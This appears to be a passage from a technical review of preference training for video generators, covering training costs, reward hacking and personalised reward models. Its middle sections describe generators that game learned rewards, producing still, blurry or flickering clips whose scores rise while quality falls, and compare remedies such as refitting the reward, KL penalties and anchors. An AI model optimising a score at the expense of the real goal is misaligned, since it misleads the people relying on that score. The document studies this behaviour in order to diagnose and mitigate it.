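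v = v_anchor + (r/b)·(v_target − v_anchor)

With b = 1, a reward of 0.5 moves the prediction halfway from the anchor to the target. A reward of −0.5 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction.

The method also works with the usual deterministic sampler and doesn't require storing intermediate latents. Choi and colleagues report that it had the highest total VBench score of the methods they tested on the small Wan model, at a much lower estimated cost than methods that train on the denoising path.

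They also found that rewards for preference and visual quality can favour nearly static videos, so they added a separate reward for movement. This raised both the dynamic degree and the total VBench score.

### Cost and fresh samples

The Diffusion-DRF experiments allow a direct comparison of costs, since all the runs used the same 16 GPUs and the same generator.

| | DPO on stored pairs | Reward gradients | Flow-GRPO |
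|---|---|---|---|
| Videos used in training | Existing pairs | A new video for each prompt | A new group for each prompt |
| Reward model | Optional, for labelling | Must be differentiable | Any source of scores |
| Information per video | Better or worse | A derivative for every colour value | One number |
| Time per training step | Not measured | 23–24 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Peak memory per GPU | Not measured | 72–75 GB | 68 GB |

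Flow-GRPO took about three times as long per step because it had to make several videos for each prompt. Total GPU time also depends on how long the model keeps improving. Gradient training with VideoReward reached its best result after 500 steps and 50 GPU-hours. Diffusion-DRF took 1,500 steps and 158 GPU-hours, close to Flow-GRPO's 167.

DPO on stored pairs makes no new videos during training, so each step takes little compute, but someone must generate and label the pairs first. Developers who already have human comparisons can use them directly. If the reward is a rule or a commercial model that returns only scores, developers can't train on the reward's gradients, but they can use reinforcement learning or use the scores to label pairs for DPO.

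Like IPO's new pairs, fresh videos mean training can address the generator's current mistakes, but they also give the reward model's errors more influence. A reward model that labels stored pairs scores each video once, before training begins, but with gradients or reinforcement learning it scores new videos at every step, which grow less like the videos it was trained on.

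## What goes wrong when a learned preference is optimised hard?

Gradient training and reinforcement learning push the generator towards the highest-scoring videos, which may be unlike any that annotators saw. The score can then keep rising while the videos stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Li and colleagues describe it in their survey as a fundamental challenge for video reward models.

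### Why a mostly accurate score fails under pressure

Suppose a generator makes three kinds of clip for a prompt. Ordinary clips score 0 and good clips score 1, which matches people's judgments. One clip in 10,000 is broken in a way that is absent from the reward model's training data, and the reward model happens to score it 4. The solution from the first section multiplies each kind's share by exp(r/β), where r is its score, so a smaller β means harder optimisation.

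| | Ordinary clips | Good clips | Broken clips | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.99% | 10.00% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 76.4% | 23.1% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 46.5% | 38.1% | 15.4% | 1.00 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.3% | 3.98 |

Moderate optimisation makes good clips almost four times as common, but with harder optimisation almost all the clips are broken, even though the reward model was right about 99.99% of the original videos. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Checking the reward model on 1,000 of the generator's videos beforehand would probably not help either, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would be broken.

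In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same sequence across language models and image generators. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also argue that compressing many qualities into one number gives very different outputs the same score, and that training drifts towards the outputs that are easiest to produce, which for a video generator are often still clips.

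*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a hypothesis that reward-gradient methods are more prone to hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradients. But in its own experiments, reinforcement learning also led to hacking under a wide range of rewards.

### What hacked videos look like

Video studies report loss of movement more often than any other symptom. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), fine-tuning a video-editing model on a reward reduced motion by 61%, while the CLIP score for the match with the text improved. The motion part of that reward recognised only 23% of clips whose motion the researchers had deliberately manipulated. A reward model with an extra input for changes between frames recognised 87%, and training with it kept motion near its initial level.

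The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar drift towards static video when training with HPSv3, a later version of the image reward HPSv2. The developers' motion reward model also favoured particular colours, so they converted videos to greyscale before scoring them. Liu, He and Li list oversaturated colours and visible artifacts among the problems that appear late in training, while scores are still rising.

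The other common symptoms are grid-like patterns and outputs that all look alike. Su, Han and colleagues observed both, along with loss of movement, in one set of experiments.

### CoRe: what happens to a fixed reward

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan with a reward model that, like PRISM, scores noisy latents. The reward model takes its features from the eighth block of the generator's own network. The researchers first trained it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then froze its scoring layers and used its gradients to train the generator.

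Su and colleagues argue that scoring latents makes reward hacking faster because small changes to a latent can move the score without a decoder in between, and the gradient passes through only one denoising step. In their first run, the score approached its ceiling within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around training step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

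In a second run, they added the ordinary flow-matching loss as an anchor, which slowed the decline:

| | Start | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 97.04 | 97.59 |
| Spread of generated videos | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

VBench tested dynamic degree on 72 videos, so the number that moved fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose because a subject changes little in a still clip. The last row shows the distance between similar videos in the reward model's features, scaled so that the reference videos equal 1. The generated videos started more varied than the reference videos and ended up about a quarter closer together.

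In a separate check on 256 generated and 256 reference latents, the error appeared in the scores of the generated ones. Their average score rose from 0.67 to 0.78, while that of the reference latents stayed between 0.54 and 0.56. In a larger sample, generated latents formed a separate cluster, and only 1.3% of each latent's nearest neighbours came from the other group. The reward model had no training examples in the region of that cluster. However, it already scored generated latents higher at the start, so its error predates any change to the generator.

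The paper's figures for a fixed reward are not fully consistent. Another table gives a dynamic degree almost unchanged at about 67 at step 500, but an imaging quality of only 60.01. Fixed rewards caused damage in both cases, but it is unclear whether movement or picture quality degrades first.

A more accurate reward model lasted longer, though accuracy was not the only factor. Su and colleagues built reward models from four different blocks of the network and counted how many updates each lasted before fewer than 30% of videos moved. The best one, with 76.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, lasted 850 updates. One with 71.6% accuracy lasted 290, and one with 68.2% lasted 420.

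### Refitting the reward as the generator changes

Their remedy, CoRe, keeps retraining the reward model's scoring layers. In each round, the generator makes new videos, the scoring layers take ten training steps, and the generator then takes one. The reward model's loss compares three latents for the same prompt, a generated one (g), a preferred reference video (w) and a less preferred one (l):

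L = −log σ(r_w − r_g) − 0.5·log σ(r_w − r_l)

The first term lowers the scores of the generator's current videos relative to good videos. On its own, it would teach the reward model only to tell the two groups apart, perhaps by an artifact that no viewer would notice. The second term trains the reward model to keep ranking good videos above bad ones.

CoRe also changes the generator's training objective. Its loss includes max(0, r_w − r_g), which is zero once the generated video's score (r_g) reaches that of the good video for the same prompt (r_w), so raising the score further does not reduce this term. The loss also includes a kernel anchor, which pulls the generated video's features towards those of the good video, and the ordinary flow-matching loss.

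Refitting without the first two of these safeguards failed. That version trained the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9, but the reward model could barely separate the two groups and scored both near 0.55. The generator therefore never reached the target, and training kept trying to raise its score. Dynamic degree rose to 89.67 at step 300, then fell to 77.78 at step 400 and 19.44 at step 750. With a higher learning rate, it fell from 83.72 to 16.67 in 100 steps.

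To separate the effects, Su and colleagues trained three versions from the same checkpoint. The untrained model's dynamic degree was 68.06. It fell to 56.94 with the fixed target and stayed close to the starting value, at 69.44, with the relative one. Adding the kernel anchor raised it to between 81.9 and 84.7. The researchers explain that the anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the matching video, so the extra movement comes from imitation rather than from the reward.

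With about eight GPU-hours of training, CoRe raised Wan's VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92 and its VBench-2.0 total from 56.3 to 58.03. However, its VBench lead over SIPO, a variant of DPO, is only 0.14 points, and all the evidence comes from automatic benchmarks. The ablation tables are also inconsistent. The main table gives CoRe an average of 84.05 over six dimensions, compared with 81.38 for the untrained model. The appendix lists lower values for picture quality and beauty, and the better of its two CoRe runs averages 81.38 over the same six dimensions, equal to the untrained model's average.

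Su and colleagues say their reference videos, which serve as the anchor, are real, but they name the VideoDPO pairs as their training data. VideoDPO built those pairs from generated videos ranked by a formula modelled on VBench. If Su and colleagues used the pairs unchanged, the reward reflected VBench's standards from the start and included no human judgements. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how a fixed score fails, but weaker evidence that CoRe brings videos closer to what people like.

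### Gaps between scores

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to make the reward model harder to exploit before training the generator. They began with noise in the labels. Five annotators judged single videos as pass or fail and compared videos in pairs. Agreement was 77.33% for single videos and 54.67% for pairs. Part of this difference is probably because pairs had more possible answers, since Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs.

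The researchers therefore collected pass-or-fail labels for 250,000 videos and paired each passing video with a failing one, often from a different prompt. The labels covered deformed subjects, physical plausibility and whether the video matched the prompt. Pass-or-fail labels work well for such faults, but they don't record which of two good clips people prefer.

As the VideoReward team had found, training only on pairs with a winner doesn't keep the scores of equally good videos together. A few may score far above the rest because of some superficial feature, and the generator will then move towards that feature. Lian and colleagues added pairs of two passing videos, with the loss

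L = −½·log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½·log σ(r_B − r_A)

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so shrinking every gap between scores equally would not change the advantages. But if one video in a group of eight scores above seven equal ones, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1.53 for the best of eight evenly spaced scores. Removing such outliers prevents one video from dominating the update.

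Lian and colleagues used three versions of the reward model to train HunyuanVideo. The last two columns show the trained generator's human fidelity on VBench-2.0 and its motion score from VideoReward.

| Reward model's training | Accuracy | Average gap between pass and fail | Human fidelity | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass–fail pairs only | 77.63% | Not given | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With pairs of passing videos | 78.48% | 3.72 | 0.900 | 0.330 |
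| With these pairs and a pass-or-fail loss | 78.32% | 2.97 | 0.883 | 0.115 |

The last two reward models were almost equally accurate, yet the generators trained on them differed. Lian and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs a large gap between the scores of good and bad videos as well as high accuracy. Since GRPO ignores overall scale, the gap can only matter relative to the other score differences in a group. This fits their explanation that the added loss pushes scores towards two values, one for pass and one for fail, which leaves little information for ranking videos of similar quality.

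A useful reward model therefore needs to score two videos differently when people see a difference between them, and the same when they don't. Accuracy on pairs doesn't measure this, because it only counts which video scored higher, not by how much. Oddly, training HunyuanVideo directly on VideoReward's motion score raised that score less than training on SoliReward's score did. It rose from −0.098 to 0.161, about half the level reached by training on SoliReward's score.

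### When one part of the reward rises at another's expense

Most video rewards add up several scores, which gives the generator another way to raise its reward without making better videos. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025), Li, Liang and colleagues describe generators that raised a motion score through flicker or camera shake. They compared their own method, TaRoS, with a version of Wan trained with DanceGRPO on the sum of VideoReward's three scores.

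| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Wan | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 |
| Fixed sum | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 |
| TaRoS | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 |

With the fixed sum, visual quality fell slightly even though it was part of the reward, because gains in text alignment more than made up for the loss.

The second problem TaRoS addresses is saturation, where all the videos for a prompt receive nearly the same score as training continues. TaRoS recalculates the weight of each score for every group of videos, based on whether the group's average has reached a set threshold and how unevenly the score is distributed within the group. In the example from the previous section, the unevenness index is 0.17 for the varied group, with rewards from 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.0005 for the similar group, with rewards from 0.50 to 0.53.

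TaRoS can shift weight from a saturated score to an informative one, but it still divides the combined reward by its standard deviation. If every score has saturated, this division amplifies noise, as it does in ordinary GRPO. Replacing VideoReward with a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model delayed saturation but did not prevent it.

Li, Liang and colleagues prefer the larger model partly because its average scores for real stock footage were similar across subjects, while VideoReward's varied widely. A generator could exploit such variation by switching to subjects that score higher. But low variation alone doesn't show that a model scores videos well, since a model that gave every video the same score would have no variation. In a study with 65 raters, 52% of answers on visual quality favoured TaRoS over untrained Wan and 17% favoured Wan. The researchers say their method reduces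 reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

### SHIFT: a motion reward without human labels

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, worked on generators that animate a still image. They first tried directly minimising the error in predicting changes in brightness from how each point in the picture moves. This error should be small when movement is natural, but minimising it produced blurry, static videos. They therefore trained a network to tell real videos from generated ones by their patterns of error, and used its output as the reward. A second network did the same with the paths of tracked points over the whole clip.

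The generator's loss combines ordinary training on real videos with training on its own videos, each weighted by its reward minus the group's average. Ye and colleagues chose not to divide this weight by the standard deviation. The table shows the results as they added parts to the method. The first two columns are averages of VBench dimensions, and a lower FVD is better.

| Version | Appearance | Motion | FVD |
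|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 83.68 | 85.89 | 395.87 |
| Short-term motion reward | 81.62 | 91.01 | 502.60 |
| Plus the same noise level for both parts of the loss | 82.53 | 87.18 | 472.20 |
| Plus refitting the reward | 83.06 | 87.28 | 451.20 |
| Plus long-term motion reward | 83.63 | 86.98 | 401.76 |

The first reward produced the highest motion score and the worst damage. Refitting recovered about half a point of appearance without lowering motion. Using every safeguard removed almost all the damage, but also most of the gain in motion. The choice of reward network mattered more than any single safeguard. A smaller network raised motion to 94.72, but appearance fell to 77.27 and FVD rose to 636.2. Ye and colleagues attribute this to texture artifacts that the smaller network scored as movement.

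Like CoRe's refitted score, this reward is based on the assumption that the reference videos are better than the generator's own. That is reasonable for physical movement, where real footage is correct by definition, but it gives little indication of which of two plausible movements a viewer would enjoy more.

### Correcting the score or limiting its use

The remedies fall into two groups. Some change what the reward model measures, and others leave its errors in place and reduce their influence.

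| Remedy | Effect | Does it correct the score? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Keeps the generator near the reference model | No |
| Early stopping | Ends training before the videos get worse | No |
| Ordinary training on real videos | Pulls the generator back towards the data | No |
| Several rewards | Adds qualities that one score misses | Partly, for faults that developers foresee |
| Ties between good videos | Removes score gaps that people did not see | Partly |
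| Refitting on assumed labels | Lowers unsupported scores for current videos | Partly, if the assumption holds |
| Refitting on new human judgements | Teaches the reward model about current videos | Yes, for those videos |

A KL penalty works in the opening example, where a β of 1 nearly excludes the broken clips. But it penalises every departure from the reference model, including changes viewers would like. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) reports that adding the penalty usually made videos look better but led to worse rewards, which the paper attributes to hacking. The penalty also has to apply throughout denoising. Flow-DPO's time-dependent β nearly removed it at high noise levels, and text alignment got worse.

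Stopping early can work well. Without its two safeguards, CoRe averaged 83.60 on six VBench dimensions at step 300, close to the 84.05 that the main table gives for the full method. But there isn't always a good moment to stop. In *Diffusion-DRF*, training on VideoReward improved the generator at first and then made it worse, while training on PickScore soon took it below its starting point. Finding a good moment also requires a second measure of quality, because the reward may keep rising after quality starts to fall.

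Real videos as an anchor involve a similar trade-off. Ye and colleagues varied the anchor's weight relative to the reward:

| Weight of the anchor | Rise in reward after nine epochs | Rise in FVD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 44% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5% |

Su and colleagues likewise saw no clear upward trend in the anchored reward over 2,500 updates. The anchor also biases the model towards whatever the extra training data and the ordinary loss favour, which may not be what viewers prefer. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on real videos alone, without any reward, its dynamic degree fell from 0.67 to 0.33.

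Adding rewards brings in new information. LongCat's motion reward counteracted the stillness that HPSv3 encouraged, but it helped because the developers had already noticed the problem. A quality can still degrade when it is included in the summed reward, as Wan-R1's maze fidelity and the visual quality in the TaRoS experiment show. Someone also has to choose a weight for each added reward.

Refitting the reward model addresses the cause most directly, because it adds training examples from the generator's current output. Whether the score improves then depends on the quality of the new labels. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a reward model and a generator that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on shared shortcuts, and they consider human preference data necessary to prevent this. CoRe and SHIFT avoid collecting such data by assuming that reference videos are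 better than generated ones, so a generated video counts as worse even if people would prefer it.

New human judgements avoid this error, but they are slow to collect. Within a few hundred updates, Su and colleagues' generator left the region where its reward was reliable, and the whole CoRe run took about two hours. Annotators cannot work that fast, so in practice a developer has to limit each round of training and collect new comparisons before the next.

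## Can training respect differences in taste instead of averaging them?

New human judgements can correct a reward model's errors, but if a developer pools them into one score, the generator still learns one taste for everybody. If 60% of people want one kind of video and 40% want another, optimising strongly for that score nearly eliminates the second kind. A developer could instead model the spread of opinions, let users say which qualities matter to them, or learn the tastes of each person or of a few groups.

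### Ratings as a distribution

In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to model video quality as a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They used Video-Bench, a public dataset of 8,799 videos from seven generators, in which four people rated each video on nine criteria. Their experiments cover two of these criteria: whether the action matches the prompt, and the quality of movement.

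They first sorted the videos by how closely the raters agreed. A video kept its ratings if all four people gave the same score, or if only one person differed, by a single point. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5 pass this test. Ratings of 3, 3, 4 and 4 fail it despite being close together, and so do ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5, which are at opposite ends of the scale. About 29% of the videos failed on action and 43% on movement. They then trained a scoring model on the videos that passed and used it to give the others new scores.

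Zhai and colleagues treat careless answers and differences in taste as noise, so this procedure removes both. The scoring model may also be poorly prepared to decide close cases. If people agree mainly about videos with obvious faults, as the TasteRoute annotators did, the model learns mostly from those videos.

The reward model predicts a distribution over possible scores, and training compares this distribution with a target. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. However, the target is a single point y, the video's cleaned label, so all the predicted probability has to move to y. In the simplest case, with one criterion, the distance is

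W = E|z − y|

where z is a score drawn from the predicted distribution. W is zero only if the model puts all its probability on y. Suppose four people rate a video 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the scoring model replaces their ratings with a 3:

| Predicted distribution | Distance to the cleaned label | Distance to the four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All on 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Half on 1, half on 5 | 2 | 0 |

Training favours the first prediction, a score none of the four people gave. To preserve their disagreement, the developer would have to use the original ratings as the target. Even then, GRPO needs one number per video, and averaging the four ratings gives 3 again.

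Cleaned labels could still produce a better average. On held-out pairs without ties, cleaning raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.30% to 83.33% on action and from 86.36% to 87.88% on movement. These percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 66, so the gains are two pairs and one pair. With ties included, the gains are two pairs on action and six on movement, out of 99. The effect on generators was more consistent. Three generators scored 1.4 to 2.1 points higher on an average of seven automatic measures when trained with the reward model from cleaned labels instead of the one from uncleaned labels.

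Zhai and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty in GRPO with a Wasserstein distance. In their formula, this is the distance between the trained generator and the reference model, so it keeps the two close, as the KL penalty does. It contains no human ratings, although they describe it as guiding the generator towards the distribution of human preferences. Wan averaged 68.02 with the KL penalty and 69.58 with the new term, but it reached 70.87 when they used the same cleaned reward with Flow-GRPO, so the new term may not be needed. They evaluated the trained generators only with automatic scores.

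### Weights that the user sets

People can agree that one clip is sharper and another moves better, and still prefer different clips. Liu and colleagues developed a method for such cases, Flow-NRG, which keeps the scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separate until a user requests a video. The user gives each score a weight, and the weighted sum guides the generator as it removes the noise, without any retraining.

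The method aims for the distribution

p(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) · exp(w·r(x, c))

which is the solution from the first section with w in place of 1/β. To sample from it, the program changes the velocity at each step:

v_new = v − w · t/(1 − t) · ∇r(x_t, c)

The gradient ∇r points towards higher scores. It has a minus sign because Liu and colleagues define the velocity as pointing towards the noise, and generation moves in the opposite direction.

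The factor t/(1 − t) follows from the relation between velocity and probability. If p_t is the distribution of noisy latents at time t, the velocity is

v = −(x_t + t·∇log p_t(x_t)) / (1 − t)

Multiplying p_t by exp(w·r) adds w·∇r to the gradient of its logarithm, which changes the velocity by −w·t/(1 − t)·∇r. The factor t/(1 − t) is 9 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5 and 0.11 at t = 0.1, so guidance is strongest early in sampling, when the layout of the scene takes shape. The factor is infinite at t = 1, so the program omits guidance there.

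The method also needs a reward model that can score noisy latents. Like PRISM, Liu and colleagues' reward model uses the generator's early layers and learns from pairs of videos with the same noise added to both. This training assumes that the noise doesn't change which video people prefer, so the guidance is only approximate. An exact score would have to account for every finished video that a noisy latent could still become.

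The table shows how often VideoReward scored the guided video higher than the original generator's, for different weights on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment.

| Weights | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 61% | 46% | 70% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 67% | 64% | 61% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.6 | 69% | 68% | 53% |
| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86% | 93% | 27% |

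The weights clearly work as controls. With no weight on text alignment, picture and movement improve most, but the original generator follows the prompt better in about 73% of cases. The first row is the only one whose unrounded percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 71, so it may come from a smaller set of prompts. With 71 prompts, 46% can't be distinguished from an even split. The win rates also come from a reward model, so they don't show whether users who set their own weights liked the results better.

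Suitable weights may be hard to find. Lowering the weight on text alignment from 0.8 to 0.6 reduced its win rate by almost eight points, and users would have to discover such effects by trial and error. The weights also change only how much each quality counts, so everyone still shares the same definition of visual quality. If the visual score penalises film grain, a user who loves grain can only lower the weight on the whole score, which may also let through deformed hands.

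### Learning one person's taste

A system can infer what people like from their choices instead of asking them for weights. Tam and colleagues did this with a router, also called TasteRoute, that picks a generator for each request, within a price limit, before any generator has produced a video. A pretrained network converts the request into a vector, and the router learns vectors for the generators and the user. Small networks combine these vectors into a preference score for each generator.

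The researchers trained one router per annotator on that person's rankings alone, and compared it with a router trained on the same number of rankings from all nine annotators. The pooled router did better with fewer than about ten rankings. Beyond that, the personal router did better, and it was still improving at the largest amount of data. Since each ranking covered up to six videos, a new user might have to judge as many as 60 videos before a personal router became worthwhile.

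On pairs where two annotators disagreed, the personal router was 55.2% accurate, only slightly better than chance. Two other personalised methods reached 52.4% and 52.2%.

Personalisation helped mostly where tastes overlapped. Tam and colleagues looked at 120 groups of annotators who judged the same request. In the 54 groups where some annotators shared a favourite, personalisation raised the rate at which the router picked a person's favourite from 36.7% to 50.1%. In the other 66, the rate rose only from 25.9% to 28.7%, which could be chance. They conclude that the router mostly corrects the consensus and does little to resolve conflicts between users.

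The router's task is difficult partly because it has to predict a person's reaction from the request and the choice of generator alone, without the video as input. The same generator can make a good clip for one request and a poor one for the next. The router also can't supply a kind of video that none of the available generators makes.

Research on still images has gone further. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, used the choices of 631 people in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image comparisons. A vision-language model checked 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, and a second network compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions. A third network learned to score any image on all 50. A user's overall score for an image is

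r_u(x, c) = (G + b_u) · s(x, c)

Here s is the list of 50 scores, G contains the weights that everyone shares, and b_u contains user u's differences from those weights. The researchers fitted the weights to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty keeps b_u small unless a user's choices support a larger difference, so someone with few recorded choices gets nearly the shared weights.

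Suppose one dimension measures how photographic an image looks and has a shared weight of 1, and a user who likes illustrations has a departure of −1.5. If two images differ only by one point on this dimension, the shared weights predict that 73% of people choose the more photographic one. This user's weight is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so looking more photographic counts against an image, and the predicted chance that they choose the more photographic one is 38%.

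Personal weights predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for one set of weights shared by all users. Bai and colleagues held out individual pairs, so if a user judged several pairs for one prompt, some may have appeared in training and others in the test. The 77.1% isn't comparable with TasteRoute's 55.2% because it covers all kinds of pairs, including those on which nearly everyone would agree, and because Bai and colleagues' model takes the images as input.

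To make an image for a particular user, the program adjusts the initial noise in 30 steps to raise the finished image's personal score, leaving the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, unchanged. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a profile of the user's taste from ten of their recorded choices, then compared the personalised images with ordinary output. It judged the personalised image the better match in 63.0% of comparisons. The figure was 58.5% for PPD, a method that fine-tunes the generator to take a representation of the user's taste as an extra input, and 55.7% for adding a written profile to the prompt.

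General quality scores hardly changed, which suggests that the advantage came from matching the profile more closely, not from making images that anyone would find better. But the users never judged the new images, and a language model's profile based on ten choices may describe a person's taste poorly.

Among other image methods, *Draw Your Mind* (2025) adds personal preferences to the encoded prompt without fine-tuning the generator. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts edits to users' stated likes and dislikes. For a user who favours unicorns and rainbows, its system adds them to helmets, guitars and watchtowers. Someone who likes unicorns may not want them on every object, so a system also has to learn when a preference applies.

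The word "personalized" can be misleading in this field. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes a reward model for images and video that adapts its criteria to the content of each comparison, not to the individual viewer.

The largest test for video was in advertising. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with more than 400 million daily users. One model uses a person's past behaviour to predict codes for the subjects and styles likely to interest them. A language model turns the codes into a shot-by-shot script, and AI agents produce the advertisement with existing video generators and editing tools. Making a video takes too long to do while someone waits, so the system stores finished videos by code and shows the closest match. People with the same codes can get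 the same video.

Training uses the reward

R = R_feedback − Σ_c λ_c · max(0, τ_c − R_c)

R_feedback combines actual responses, such as clicks and purchases, with predicted ones. The sum covers two criteria, video quality and the match with the predicted interests. If the score R_c on either criterion is below the required level τ_c, the video loses λ_c for each missing point. Scores above τ_c earn no bonus.

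Advertising revenue rose by 1.87% over the stronger of two existing systems, which Cheng and colleagues credit to personalised generation. However, their new codes alone raised revenue by 0.90% while the system was still choosing from existing videos, so the generated videos and the additional training account for only about half the gain. Higher revenue also doesn't show that viewers enjoyed the advertisements more.

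Kuaishou trained the models that predict interests and plan the videos, while TasteRoute trained only the choice of generator. Neither experiment shows the effect of fine-tuning a video generator itself to individual tastes.

### A few tastes instead of one

A developer could also assume that the public consists of several groups, each with its own score function. If group k makes up a share π_k of the public, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers A to B is

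P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k · σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

This is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. It can represent disagreements that a single score distorts, even when the majority's preferences form no circle. Suppose people rank three clips for the same prompt like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of people | Photographic | Lightly stylised | Cartoon |
| 45% of people | Lightly stylised | Cartoon | Photographic |

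The photographic clip beats each of the others by 55 to 45, but a single Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives the lightly stylised clip the highest score. This is because the model, at its best fit, reproduces each clip's total share of wins, summed over its two pairings. The lightly stylised clip totals 1.45 (0.45 against the photographic clip and 1 against the cartoon), while the photographic clip totals 1.10 and the cartoon 0.45.

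The fitted scores are about 0.53 for the lightly stylised clip, 0 for the photographic one and −0.99 for the cartoon. These scores imply that 63% of people prefer the lightly stylised clip to the photographic one, but only 45% do. Which clip scores highest depends on which videos the developer includes in the dataset. Without the cartoon, the photographic clip scores highest. The lightly stylised clip may well be a good compromise, though, since nobody ranks it last.

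Two score functions, one for each group, can reproduce all of these votes. To fit them, a developer needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them. Suppose one group, 55% of the public, chooses photographic clips 90% of the time, and the other group chooses them 10% of the time. Someone who rejects the photographic clip twice has a 1.5% chance of belonging to the first group. Real tastes are unlikely to separate so cleanly, given TasteRoute's 55.2%. A developer could not fit such a model to VideoReward's training data, because it keeps only one final answer per question.

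Bai and colleagues' combination of shared and personal weights is the closest visual example among these methods. It gives each user a position on common dimensions of taste instead of assigning users to groups.

Developers who know which groups exist still have to decide what to show a viewer whose group they don't know. The table assumes two groups, 60% and 40% of viewers, each satisfied only by its own kind of video. The first three columns of figures give the chance that one video satisfies a viewer, and the last column gives the chance that at least one of four videos satisfies someone in the smaller group.

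| What the generator makes | Larger group | Smaller group | Whole public | Smaller group, four videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of training on the pooled score, β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 59.7% | 6.6% |
| Both kinds, in proportion to group size | 60% | 40% | 52% | 87.0% |
| Both kinds equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% | 93.8% |

If a service shows only one video and wants to satisfy as many people as possible, the pooled score works best. If it shows four, it could generate each kind of video in proportion to the size of the group that prefers it, and 97% of the larger group would still find at least one video of the kind they prefer. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much the smaller group's satisfaction should count, and more preference data can't settle that.

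### When an average is good enough

Averaging works well for many of the faults that preference training is meant to remove. TasteRoute's annotators mostly agreed about which videos were bad, and nearly everyone benefits from correctly formed hands. For these faults, pooling several people's answers cancels some of their mistakes, whereas a personal model learns from one person's answers, including the mistakes.

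Personalisation can make predictions worse for some kinds of video. In a separate test of TasteRoute, adding information about the annotator raised the overall success rate from 34.1% to 36.8%, but lowered it by 5.6 percentage points on requests for cartoons or 3D animation. Annotators agreed unusually often about fault-free videos of this kind, so there was less individual taste to learn.

Separate generators for each user would also take a lot of compute and storage. *ViPer* (2024) reports fine-tuning Stable Diffusion separately for each user, with a reward for images that matched a description of the user's taste. The reward was easy to exploit. The images lost variety as training continued, and in severe cases the generator ignored the prompt and kept producing the same high-scoring pictures. Bai and colleagues avoid most of the extra compute and storage by keeping only 50 weights per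 user, although adjusting the noise makes each image slower to generate.

Personalised models also require records of each person's preferences. Bai and colleagues warn that these records and the learned weights may reveal sensitive information, and that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences. A developer who trains a pooled reward model can delete the link between annotators and their answers, but then cannot study differences in taste later.

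The two approaches can be combined by using pooled judgements to remove faults and personal judgements to choose between videos without them. TasteRoute already has one component that predicts whether a generator's video will be acceptable and another that predicts personal preference, but its experiments used only preference to choose generators.

### People other than the user

Personalisation aims to please the user, but a video can also affect the people it shows and those who come across it later. *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 51,691 comparisons between generated videos, with helpfulness and safety judged separately. Annotators chose the more helpful video based on how well it followed the prompt, how correct and informative it was, and how it looked. They also checked each video and its prompt for 12 kinds of harm, such as gore, child abuse and racial discrimination,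 and chose the safer video.

For prompts that might lead to harmful videos, people's choices of the more helpful video and the safer video conflicted 53.39% of the time. Two unrelated choices would conflict half the time, so the figure mainly shows that the video people found more helpful barely predicts which one they considered safer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness would therefore give little protection against harm. Dai and colleagues instead take the figure as evidence of a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

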